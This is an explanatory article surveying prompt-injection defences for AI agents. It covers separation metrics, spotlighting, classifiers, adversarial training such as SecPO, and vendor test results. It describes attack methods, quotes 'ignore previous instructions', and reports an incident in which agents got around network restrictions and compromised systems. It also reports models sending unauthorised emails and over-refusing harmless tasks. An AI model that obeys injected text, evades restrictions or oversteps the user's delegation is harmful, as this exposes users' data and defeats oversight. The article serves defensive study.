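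A low failure rate also protects less when the attacker can keep trying. If each hostile message has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being obeyed, an attacker who sends a thousand has a 63% chance that at least one will work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The evidence is the record of such defences in language models and, earlier, in image classifiers. That record is a good reason not to rely on a model alone, but it doesn't prove that every future model will fail.

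### Measuring separation

Before 2024, researchers often blamed prompt injection on a lack of separation without having an agreed way to measure it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a formal definition. They treat a model `g` as a function with two arguments, one for instructions and one for data. A test case consists of a task `s`, some data `d` and a probe `x`, which is an extra instruction unrelated to the task. The separation score is

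```
sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]
```

Here `D` measures how much two output distributions differ, and `E` is the average over test cases. The model receives the same probe twice, once with the data and once with the instructions. The score is high if the model treats the two placements differently. A model that joined the instructions and data into one text would process identical text both times and score zero.

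Nobody can compute this directly, because there are far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would be very unlikely to appear otherwise. In one case, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has almost certainly answered the question.

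Suppose a model gives the telltale word in 80 of 100 cases when the probe is among the instructions, and in 60 of those 80 when the probe is in the data. Its separation score is 25%, because it kept the two apart in 20 of 80 cases. Its utility score, the share of probes it carried out when they were instructions, is 80%. Unlike the formal definition, the practical score gives no credit to a model that carries out probes only when they are in the data. Such a model would score well under the formal definition because its outputs would differ depending on where the probe was.

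The researchers ran 9,160 such cases on nine models from 2023 and 2024. They used the system message for instructions and the user message for data. They also tried prompts that told the model which part to obey, and further training:

| Model | Separation / utility, plain | With the best prompt found | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | not tested |
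| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% / 79.2% | 89.5% / 83.2% | not tested |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% / 67.8% | 52.6% / 62.3% | 95.5% / 50.0% |

More capable models did not separate instructions from data better. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models often scored well because they couldn't manage two tasks at once. Further training produced high separation but made the models worse at carrying out real instructions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stand out because a good prompt raised both of their scores to a high level. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped write the test cases, but it still carried out hundreds of probes that it should have treated as data.

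The plain scores are a slightly unfair measure of these old models, because developers had trained them to follow instructions in user messages. The probes were also harmless questions, whereas a real attacker would adapt the text to the model, so the score only measures how often a model confuses instructions with data when it is not under attack. The later work on role markers adds evidence about the causes and suggests that a high score may come from shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar text.

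### A claimed proof of impossibility

Pant and colleagues claim to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in a large class of models. Their theorem applies when trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal processing, nothing in the design enforces a boundary between them, and the same processing produces decisions such as whether to call a tool. It does not cover models that process each kind of text separately or block attention between them, or systems in which an outside program authorises tool calls.

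The proof begins with how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the source was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

```
error = (1 − TV) / 2
```

where `TV`, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At 0.9, for instance, the best guess is wrong 5% of the time. Some overlap is certain for the vectors of single words, since the same word has the same vector everywhere. In later layers, where the vectors also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume it. They next observe that attention carries untrusted text into the model's decisions. Finally, they argue that training covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can express the same content in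 endlessly many ways. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore can't guarantee correct behaviour on all the others.

Training doesn't guarantee the property, but that doesn't show that the property fails, which is the proof's conclusion. Testing a sorting program on a finite number of lists doesn't guarantee that it sorts every list, yet many sorting programs do.

The property is also narrower than resistance to injection. Pant and colleagues call it Semantic-Faithful Control, and it requires a model to make the same decision whenever two untrusted texts mean the same thing. A mail assistant that forwarded the invoices no matter how the stranger phrased the request would satisfy it. The argument supports the claim that training and testing alone can't certify a model of this kind as safe against every wording, and David C's more cautious conclusion requires nothing stronger.

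### When the user wants the instruction followed

Suppose a colleague writes "move our meeting to three" in one of the replies about Thursday. This instruction reaches the model in a tool result, just as the stranger's instruction did, but the user wants the assistant to act on it.

Under Zverev and colleagues' definition, a model must never carry out an instruction in the data. Their paper opens with a mail client whose instructions are not to act on requests in emails. When the user asks for a summary, the client also sends a confirmation that one of the emails requested, which counts as a failure. The meeting can still fit such a rule if the user's request is specific enough. The user asked for a time that suits everyone, so the assistant can read the colleague's sentence as information about when the colleague is free. But if the user says only "deal with my email", the assistant has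 to learn from the messages what to do. OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to avoid requests that broad, because they make it easier for hidden text to take control of the agent. The advice is sensible, but people who follow it give up some of what they wanted an assistant for.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) discusses a softer rule based on "trust layers", in which system instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above those in tool data. This resembles OpenAI's order of roles. The rule works well when an email contradicts the user. But the stranger's request for invoices doesn't contradict anything the user said about Thursday's meeting, and a ranking by channel can't distinguish it from the colleague's message because both are in the same layer.

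In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) propose judging an action by what the user has delegated. They borrow from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. The assistant would have to consider who is asking, who will receive the result, whose information or interests are involved, what kind of action is requested, and on what authority the assistant would act. A colleague's request to change a shared meeting would pass easily if the user had asked the assistant to arrange that meeting, while a stranger's request for invoices would not.

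This definition fits what users want much better, but it relies on the model's judgement, which has been unreliable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other, the sender said only that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model replied to 54% of the emails that claimed permission and 50% of the others, so it often overstepped its instructions even without a false claim. A version trained to resist injections replied even more often, to 88% and 85% respectively.

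In another test, which involved no attacker, a colleague's message asked the assistant to do an internal task that the user had authorised and to send an email to an outsider that the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the email in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user explicitly said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending the email, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%.

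Better judgement may not always be enough, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a short proof of why. Imagine two situations. In one, the colleague really did write "move our meeting to three". In the other, an attacker wrote it and the user wouldn't want the meeting moved. Suppose that everything the assistant can observe is the same in both, including its memory and the results of any checks. It must then move the meeting with the same probability, `p`, in each. It makes a mistake with probability `p` in the attack and `1 − p` in the honest case:

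```
p + (1 − p) = 1
```

At least one of the two error rates is therefore 50% or more. The proof assumes that such an indistinguishable pair exists but doesn't show that any particular system has one. A reliable check, such as asking the colleague through another channel, removes the problem for that pair. The proof doesn't depend on tokens or language models, so a human secretary with the same information would face the same choice. The theorem doesn't determine how to weigh the two errors. A designer can let the assistant move meetings freely but require it to check before it sends invoices.

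*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* agrees that a ban on following instructions in data would be too strict, since agents often have to learn how to do a task from what they read. It calls for a deterministic mechanism to decide when a new instruction is safe to follow. Control-flow integrity does something comparable for processors by limiting where a running program may jump next, but the paper finds no equivalent for agents. It also compares agents with web pages under CSP. The origin of an instruction in a context window is harder to establish than that of a script, and while a website's owner decides in advance which scripts may run, a user who gives a loosely worded task hasn't decided which further instructions the agent should follow.

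Separating instructions from data would not prevent every attack, even if somebody achieved it. The paper notes that false data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions, for example by supplying a wrong value for a tool call. An email could mislead an assistant by giving the wrong address for a meeting, without telling it to do anything.

The paper's main proposal is therefore to treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats a program, and to have separate software check every action against an explicit policy. According to the paper, such controls can also fail. In one incident, OpenAI had switched off some of its models' safeguards for internal training and evaluation, and agents used a shared software-package service to get around network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI without an outside attacker directing them. The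 paper attributes this to gaps in the controls, since the package service could make requests that the agents were not allowed to make.

A complete set of checks would still need a policy to enforce. A rule against sending invoices to unknown addresses is easy to write, but a rule that lets a colleague move a meeting only when the user would agree is harder, because it has to capture what the user meant by a sentence in ordinary English. The paper lists translating such requests reliably into formal policies as an open research problem.

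## Cleaning, marking and screening untrusted text before the model reads it

Developers who can't write a complete policy for an agent can still process untrusted text before the model reads it. For example, software can remove parts of an email, mark the email as untrusted, or pass it to a classifier that looks for injections. Websites have long treated untrusted text in a similar way, and this works very well for HTML.

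### Why the method works for HTML

When a forum escapes a member's comment, its template system replaces a few characters:

```
posted:  <script>run()</script>
sent:    &lt;script&gt;run()&lt;/script&gt;
```

In the ordinary text of a page, a tag can begin only with `<`. If the forum sends the code `&lt;` instead, the browser displays a `<` without starting a tag. Other parts of a page have other special characters, such as the quotation mark that ends an attribute's value, but HTML's grammar defines them all. Like a parameterised query, escaping therefore works without having to recognise an attack, and readers still see the comment exactly as the member typed it.

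English has no character that starts an instruction, and the same request can be harmless from the user but an attack in an email. Hines, Lopez and colleagues point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) that a model may even act on instructions that an honest author wrote for human readers. There is also no way to escape a sentence, as `&lt;` escapes `<` in HTML, so that a model can read its meaning but can't act on it.

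Developers can still screen text against a list of suspicious phrases. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that strips fake role labels from untrusted text and blocks requests containing phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It intercepted all 100 attacks in a test and none of the 50 harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. But the researchers wrote the test themselves, and the attack they print as an example contains almost the same phrase as one of their rules. They warn that the result doesn't guarantee complete robustness. An attacker can express the same instruction in words that aren't on the list.

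### What cleaning removes

Cleaning works better against text that people can't see. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web were in headers, comments, metadata and other parts of a response that browsers don't display. A program that gives the model only the displayed text would drop all of these without judging their wording.

Styling hid many of the others. In 2,397 cases the text had too little contrast with its background, in 1,860 another element covered it, and in 1,358 the font was no larger than one pixel. Many injections used more than one technique. To find text hidden by styling, a cleaning program has to render the page as a browser would and inspect the result. A program that strips the markup but keeps the hidden text may do more harm than good, because it removes the structural clues that helped models ignore injections in Khodayari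 and colleagues' tests.

A more drastic kind of cleaning is to paraphrase all the untrusted text. Shi, Lin and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), using emails designed to make Gemini 1.5 send away the user's passport number. Three automated methods generated the attacks, and a second model paraphrased each email before Gemini read it. For two of the methods, the best attack's success rate fell from at least 84% to 1% or less. The third method's best attack still succeeded in 36% of attempts on the larger Gemini model and 40% on the smaller one. Paraphrasing destroys strings of odd tokens that happen to influence a model, but a faithful paraphrase preserves any instructions in the text. Paraphrasing also adds a delay, since Gemini can't start until the paraphrase is ready.

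### Delimiters and spotlighting

Marking leaves the text in place and tries to help the model recognise it as untrusted. Hines and colleagues, at Microsoft, call their version spotlighting and describe three forms of it:

```
delimiting:   << Could we make it Tuesday? >>
datamarking:  Could^we^make^it^Tuesday?
encoding:     Q291bGQgd2UgbWFrZSBpdCBUdWVzZGF5Pw==
```

Delimiting marks the beginning and end of the untrusted text. Datamarking inserts a mark throughout it. Encoding converts it to another notation, in this case base64, which capable models can read. With each method, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

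"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" tested the method on 1,000 synthetic documents, each telling the model to abandon its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, a warning against obeying them made almost no difference. Adding delimiters cut the attack success rate from around 60% to about 30%, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower scores on four standard language tests, but encoding badly damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance and was suitable only for stronger models such as GPT-4. These results were encouraging in 2024, but they come from old models and one very simple kind of attack.

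Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiters because an attacker who knows them can type the closing mark and make the rest of the text appear to be outside. They suggest a random mark that changes with every request. If it consists of `k` characters drawn from a set of `N`, an attacker's chance of guessing it is

```
1 / N^k
```

An attacker has about a one in a billion chance of guessing a random mark of five characters drawn from a set of 64. The mark resembles the nonce that a browser checks before running a script under CSP, but it gives much weaker protection because a model can still follow an instruction inside correctly placed marks.

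Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to early telephone networks, which carried control signals and voices on the same line at different frequencies. The separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people could still make free calls by imitating the control tones. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like a separate channel for language models too, but see no straightforward way to add one to current designs.

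They also admit that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. In later experiments at Google DeepMind, Shi and colleagues tested a version of it that inserted a special token after every eight characters of an email, and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack. The model may therefore have been failing to read the instruction properly, rather than recognising it as untrusted. If so, the method would probably be weaker in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word. On Gemini 1.5, inserting the tokens cut the success rate of the best attacks from 82–99% to 0–33%, but attacks adapted to the method later succeeded in 65–82% of attempts on Gemini 2.0.

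Spotlighting is still recommended. In June, Google (2026) published guidance for developers whose browser agents use WebMCP, a system through which websites offer tools to agents. It recommends delimiters for low-risk uses and base64 for high-risk ones, although base64 uses about 33% more tokens for the encoded text. Base64 prevents an attacker from typing a closing delimiter, because everything the attacker types is encoded. But the model has to decode the text to use it, and may then obey instructions in it. Google classes spotlighting as a "probabilistic" protection, which can't guarantee safety.

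### Screening with a classifier

A classifier sorts text into categories, here injections and harmless text. It usually gives each text a score, and developers choose the threshold at which their software blocks the text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure a common cause of false alarms, harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. They found these words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests. The test has 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the words, which a language model wrote and people checked. A leading open detector classified a similar sentence in the paper, "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", as an injection, apparently because of the word "ignore".

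| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless text passed | NotInject text passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 95.2% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 79.1% | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

PromptGuard, from Meta, caught nearly every attack but also flagged nearly every NotInject sentence. Llama Guard 3, a general detector of harmful content, passed almost all of NotInject but missed most attacks. InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. After training it once, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, to find which ones it classified as attacks. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The retrained detector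 did about as well as GPT-4o and took 15 milliseconds per text, compared with almost eight seconds for GPT-4o, but it still blocked one in seven ordinary harmless texts.

Some newer detectors do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own LLaDA-Guard or for Google's ShieldGemma, while Granite's rate rose from 1.8% with one suspicious word to 10.6% with three. But a good score on NotInject may not carry over to other text. Shi and colleagues mostly used ShieldGemma to screen emails for injections, and their classifier wrongly flagged 31.1% of injection-free cases with the larger Gemini 1.5 model and 82.1% with the smaller one. The harmless emails were spam, which the researchers suspect resembled the offensive material ShieldGemma was trained to detect. *PIShield* (2025) also found extremely high false alarm rates for several detectors on long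 documents.

### When attacks are rare

Even a small false alarm rate causes trouble if almost everything an agent reads is harmless. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one page in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. An agent that reads a million pages would get these alarms:

```
true alarms:   1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.99 =    99
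false alarms:  1,000,000 × 0.9999 × 0.01 = 9,999
```

There are about 100 false alarms for each true one. On the public web, the same detector could raise about 1,250 false alarms for each true one, based on the rate of about eight pages in a million that Khodayari and colleagues found. A mailbox that an attacker targets could have a much higher share of hostile text.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, designed their detector with this problem in mind. They first chose a tolerable false alarm rate and then set the threshold to match. The last column below applies their results to the illustration's one hostile page in 10,000:

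| False alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 105 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 57 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 15 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 11 |

At the strictest setting, the detector missed more than half the attacks, and most of its alarms were still false. It still did far better than its rivals, the best of which caught 9.4% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using their test data, which they later considered a mistake, so the results may look slightly better than they should. They also left out agents that call tools.

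Published catch rates can differ widely between tests. PromptGuard caught 22.8% of the attacks in Jacob and colleagues' test at its default threshold, compared with 97.1% in Li and Liu's test. The two tests used different attacks, and Jacob and colleagues didn't count text that PromptGuard labelled as a jailbreak.

False alarms cause problems whatever the software does next. Google advises developers to return an error when a classifier flags a tool's output, so that the text never reaches the agent. If the classifier wrongly flags a colleague's reply, the mail assistant could schedule Thursday's meeting without it. The software could let the user decide instead, but somebody who has dismissed 100 false alarms is unlikely to look closely at the next alarm.

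### Text without its context

Some attacks contain nothing for a classifier to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a message that read like an ordinary business email about a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant had full authority to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In tests with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time. According to OpenAI, classifiers don't usually catch such fully developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

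How untrusted text should be handled can also depend on which agent is reading it. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) note in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* that a security agent may have good reason to analyse an injection that a travel agent should never follow. They gave a classifier a structured profile of each agent's purpose and limits, and asked it to sort requests into four categories, from legitimate use to attack. On their own test of 887 cases, its average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 45% with the agent's raw configuration to 79% with the profile. The method still requires someone to supply an accurate profile, and the classifier still makes mistakes.

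A classifier that reads hostile text can itself be attacked. Shi and colleagues point out that an email could contain instructions aimed at the classifier. CSP's deterministic check doesn't have this weakness.

### The case for imperfect filters

Defenders still have good reasons to use filters despite these limits. Many current attacks are crude and repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected, so even a simple filter could stop most of them. Developers can also add a classifier without retraining the main model. Shi and colleagues note that the classifier can run while the model prepares its answer, and the software can discard the answer if the classifier flags the text. This adds little delay, but it only works if the agent waits for the classifier's result before acting.

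Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that those that work on the text were efficient but gave no robust guarantee against sophisticated attacks. Some defences that control an agent's actions make it cost up to three times as much to run. Shi and colleagues want protection at every layer because nobody can list all possible attacks, and each layer makes an attack harder and more expensive. Google likewise recommends classifiers alongside fixed limits on what the agent can do.

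Combining text filters helps more when they fail on different attacks. Cleaning removes hidden text that a classifier might miss, and a classifier may catch a crude instruction that the model would obey despite the marking. A visible, politely worded instruction in an email could get past all three if it fits the user's task. Cleaning would find no hidden text to remove, the classifier would find few suspicious words, and marking would give the email the same label as a colleague's honest reply.

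## Training models to obey only trusted instructions

Filters and marking don't change the model, which may still obey any instruction that gets past them. Developers who can retrain a model can also teach it to ignore instructions in untrusted text by training it on many examples. The resulting tendency has become much stronger since 2024, but it is still unclear how well it protects against an attacker who keeps trying.

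### From markers to preferences

*StruQ* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, combined reserved markers with fine-tuning. The markers show where the instructions and the data begin, and ordinary code deletes them from untrusted text so that an attacker can't insert them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In some of these examples, the data contained an extra instruction, and the model was trained to ignore it. If the real request was to summarise an email and the email asked for a poem, the target answer was a summary. After thousands of such examples, text in the instruction position influences the model much more than text in the data position. In the first tests, nearly all hand-written attacks failed, but computer-optimised attacks often still worked.

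*SecAlign*, a follow-up with the same lead author, added an example of what to avoid. Each training case has a resistant answer (the summary) and an obedient one (the poem), and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a later version, Meta-SecAlign, produces these pairs without human labellers. A program takes a request and its data from a general collection, then inserts a request from another example at the beginning or end of the data. The original model writes the resistant answer from the text without the insertion, and the obedient answer from the inserted request alone. In the first published results, fixed attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded less than 10% of the time.

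*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as teaching a model to give more weight to text marked as trusted. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, first published in 2024, has more than two ranks. The model should generally follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise answer as if it weren't there. OpenAI's first version treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as one to ignore. The trained GPT-3.5 model also resisted some kinds of attack that were missing from its training, but it refused more harmless requests than before.

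All three methods leave it to the model to notice a marker and remember it through a long text. *ASIDE* instead changes the vector of every data token, by rotating it 90 degrees. In two dimensions, the rotation would be

```
instruction token:  ( a, b)
data token:         (−b, a)
```

The two vectors have the same length but are perpendicular, so the model can tell them apart at any point in the text. In the first experiments, fine-tuned models with the rotation had higher separation scores than models with the same fine-tuning and no rotation, with little loss of utility. They also resisted injections better, even though their training included no attacks.

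### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Most of these early results came from attacks that predated the defence. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to find working injections, while researchers still tested defences mainly on hand-written templates. They warn that this creates a "false sense of security".

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied such attacks to a range of published defences and found that most of those that had scored well on fixed tests failed. The title refers to conditions outside the laboratory, where the defender must release a product before the attacker chooses what to send it.

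Meta-SecAlign resists fixed attacks much better than adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for ordinary tasks while attackers inject instructions to call a harmful tool. Fixed attacks succeeded in 2.2% of cases. When the attacker could adapt and had up to 800 attempts at each case, the rate was 78.8%, only slightly below the 81.3% for the same model without the defence.

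### SecPO

Chen and colleagues published SecPO in October 2026 to fix what they see as two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign, its training objective and its use of weak attacks in training. The lead author also led StruQ and SecAlign, so the group is criticising its own earlier work.

The threat model gives the attacker some advantages. The attacker knows the user's request, the harmless data around the injection and the format in which the program presents them to the model, and can query the model many times but can't inspect its weights. The problem is still narrower than the one a mail assistant faces, because the program must already be able to identify the untrusted text, and the model should never follow an instruction found there, even one that fits the user's request.

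The new objective is a small change to a standard formula. Preference training compares how strongly the model in training favours the resistant answer with how strongly a fixed copy of the original does.

```
preference = log P(resistant answer) − log P(obedient answer)

margin = β × (preference of trained model − preference of original model)

push = 1 / (1 + e^margin)
```

The constant `β` was 0.1, and `push` determines how strongly a training example changes the model. The trained model is always given the text with the injection. In Meta-SecAlign, the original model is given that text too, and because it has no defence, it often assigns a higher probability to the answer that obeys the injection. The trained model can then appear successful merely by being more secure than a very insecure model. In SecPO, the original model is given the clean text, so the trained model is compared with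 how the original would behave without an attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model's preference is −20 on the injected text and +30 on the clean text, and that the trained model's preference on the injected text has reached +10.

```
Meta-SecAlign:  margin = 0.1 × (10 + 20) =  3    push = 0.05
SecPO:          margin = 0.1 × (10 − 30) = −2    push = 0.88
```

Meta-SecAlign's formula gives this example little weight, as if the model had almost learned it, while SecPO's gives it about 19 times as much. The difference is greatest for examples where the injection most changed the original model's behaviour, which are the ones that need the most training.

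The second change is adversarial training, in which the attacks improve along with the model. For each training example, another model searched 240 candidate injections for the one that came closest to defeating the current version, and that injection was used in training. Training a Llama model with eight billion parameters this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. Chen and colleagues saved the injections and reused them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight processors. The table shows the share of cases in which an attack on the larger model succeeded.

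| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, six fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Simple tasks, adaptive search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Simple tasks, purpose-trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench, strong fixed attacks on agents | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

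The two defences look almost equally good on fixed attacks against simple tasks, but the adaptive tests show the improvement. In the first adaptive test, stronger training attacks alone lowered the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new objective lowered it to 13.3%. The model also remained useful after SecPO training, completing 90.7% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, compared with 89.7% for the original.

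The resistance also extended beyond the training examples, which were all simple text tasks without tools or images. When an attacker had 1,600 attempts to put an instruction into an image, none succeeded in three kinds of test. The same attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign at least 77% of the time. This is better evidence than a low score on familiar attacks, because a model that had only memorised what injections look like in text should have failed.

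The adaptive AgentDojo figure comes from seven successes in 80 cases, which is consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 17%. All the AgentDojo tests also used a prompt that repeats the user's request, so the results don't reflect the training alone. The Qwen model ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, unlike many agents in use.

Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still succeeded, and found that many presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, the user asked the model to repair a programming environment. According to a file in the project, the repair also required an unrelated piece of code, and the model wrote and ran the code and completed the repair. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the model also completed the user's task, so the user might have had no reason to look for a problem.

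The colleague who writes "could we make it Tuesday?" is a harder case for SecPO than its utility scores suggest. The SecPO-trained model did as well as the original model on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to change their plans because of what they read. In one task, the agent correctly checked the rating of some shoes to decide whether to buy another pair, but the user had told it in advance to do so if the rating was below 4. Following an instruction in the data only when it is consistent with the user's request is a different goal, which Chen and colleagues regard as an open problem.

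### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies with the strongest models also use adversarial training but publish less about how they do it. They report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and used the injections it generated to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers can't use it.

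OpenAI extended this approach to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, two months before GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, averaged over single queries, up from 96.23%. It resisted 99.99% of direct injections. However, the attacks come from the same family of attackers that OpenAI used in training. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training, but it mentions no such precaution for the injection tests.

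Gray Swan, an outside company, supplied a more independent test, using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions earlier in 2026. The attacks targeted agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. They were fixed, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested with its additional safeguards switched on, so the improvement can't all be due to training.

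OpenAI tested adaptive attacks on "dots", agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra and handle email and other tasks for a user. The attacker, a version of GPT-Red, had details of the agent's tools and its rules for asking the user's permission. It refined one email at a time based on the agent's responses. None of 2,638 attempts succeeded. In another test, dots received 16,600 hostile emails mixed with harmless ones, and none of the attacks succeeded.

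Human testers found attacks that worked on dots, although the automated attacker found none. Their attempts to send data to outside addresses generally failed, but the early tests led OpenAI to tighten the rules on sensitive information and on when a dot has to ask permission. OpenAI says it is still working on known vulnerabilities and considers the release justified because the attacks were hard to set up and often hard to repeat.

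Anthropic's published figures show how much depends on the kind of agent. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for up to 200 attempts:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | After 1 attempt | After 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% |
| Writing code, no extra safeguards | 0% | 0% |

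The same model never failed in the constrained coding test but failed more than half the time when it operated a computer through its screen, a difference that a single figure for "Claude" would hide. Newer models do better. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injections, but this compares it only with the company's earlier models, so customers can't tell from that claim alone how often attacks succeed.

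A model can also resist attacks by refusing legitimate work. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and attributed much of the shortfall to excessive refusals. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a utility score. Rates are also hard to compare when models run inside different agent software. On DTaP-Bench, each model ran inside different software, and the reported rates were 7.6% for the SecPO model, 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

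### Why a rate is not a boundary

Suppose a model resists 97% of injections, and each attempt succeeds independently 3% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

```
1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95
```

At Astra's average failure rate of 0.21%, the same calculation gives 19% for 100 attempts and 88% for 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. Some situations are much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attack in a hard one may achieve nothing. If an assistant always obeys a certain injection in three of 100 mailboxes and never obeys it in the other 97, the average success rate is 3%. An attacker who sends 100 copies to one randomly chosen mailbox still has only a 3% chance of success, but an attacker who sends one copy to each mailbox is certain to succeed in three of them.

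The results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. The attack success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth, so the simple formula was much too pessimistic here, presumably because some of the test scenarios were far more resistant than others.

It can also be too optimistic. An attacker who sees how the agent responded can improve the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise with each one. Many customers use the same model, so an injection that works on one of them may work on thousands of others at the first attempt.

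A test with no successes has similar problems. The 2,638 attempts against dots belonged to 100 chains, each refining a single email. Attempts in the same chain resemble one another, so the number of chains is a more cautious measure of the evidence. If 3% of chains like these would eventually succeed, a test of 100 independent chains would still find no success about 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as above. The result suggests that dots resists this attacker well, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate that would matter to a company with a million users.

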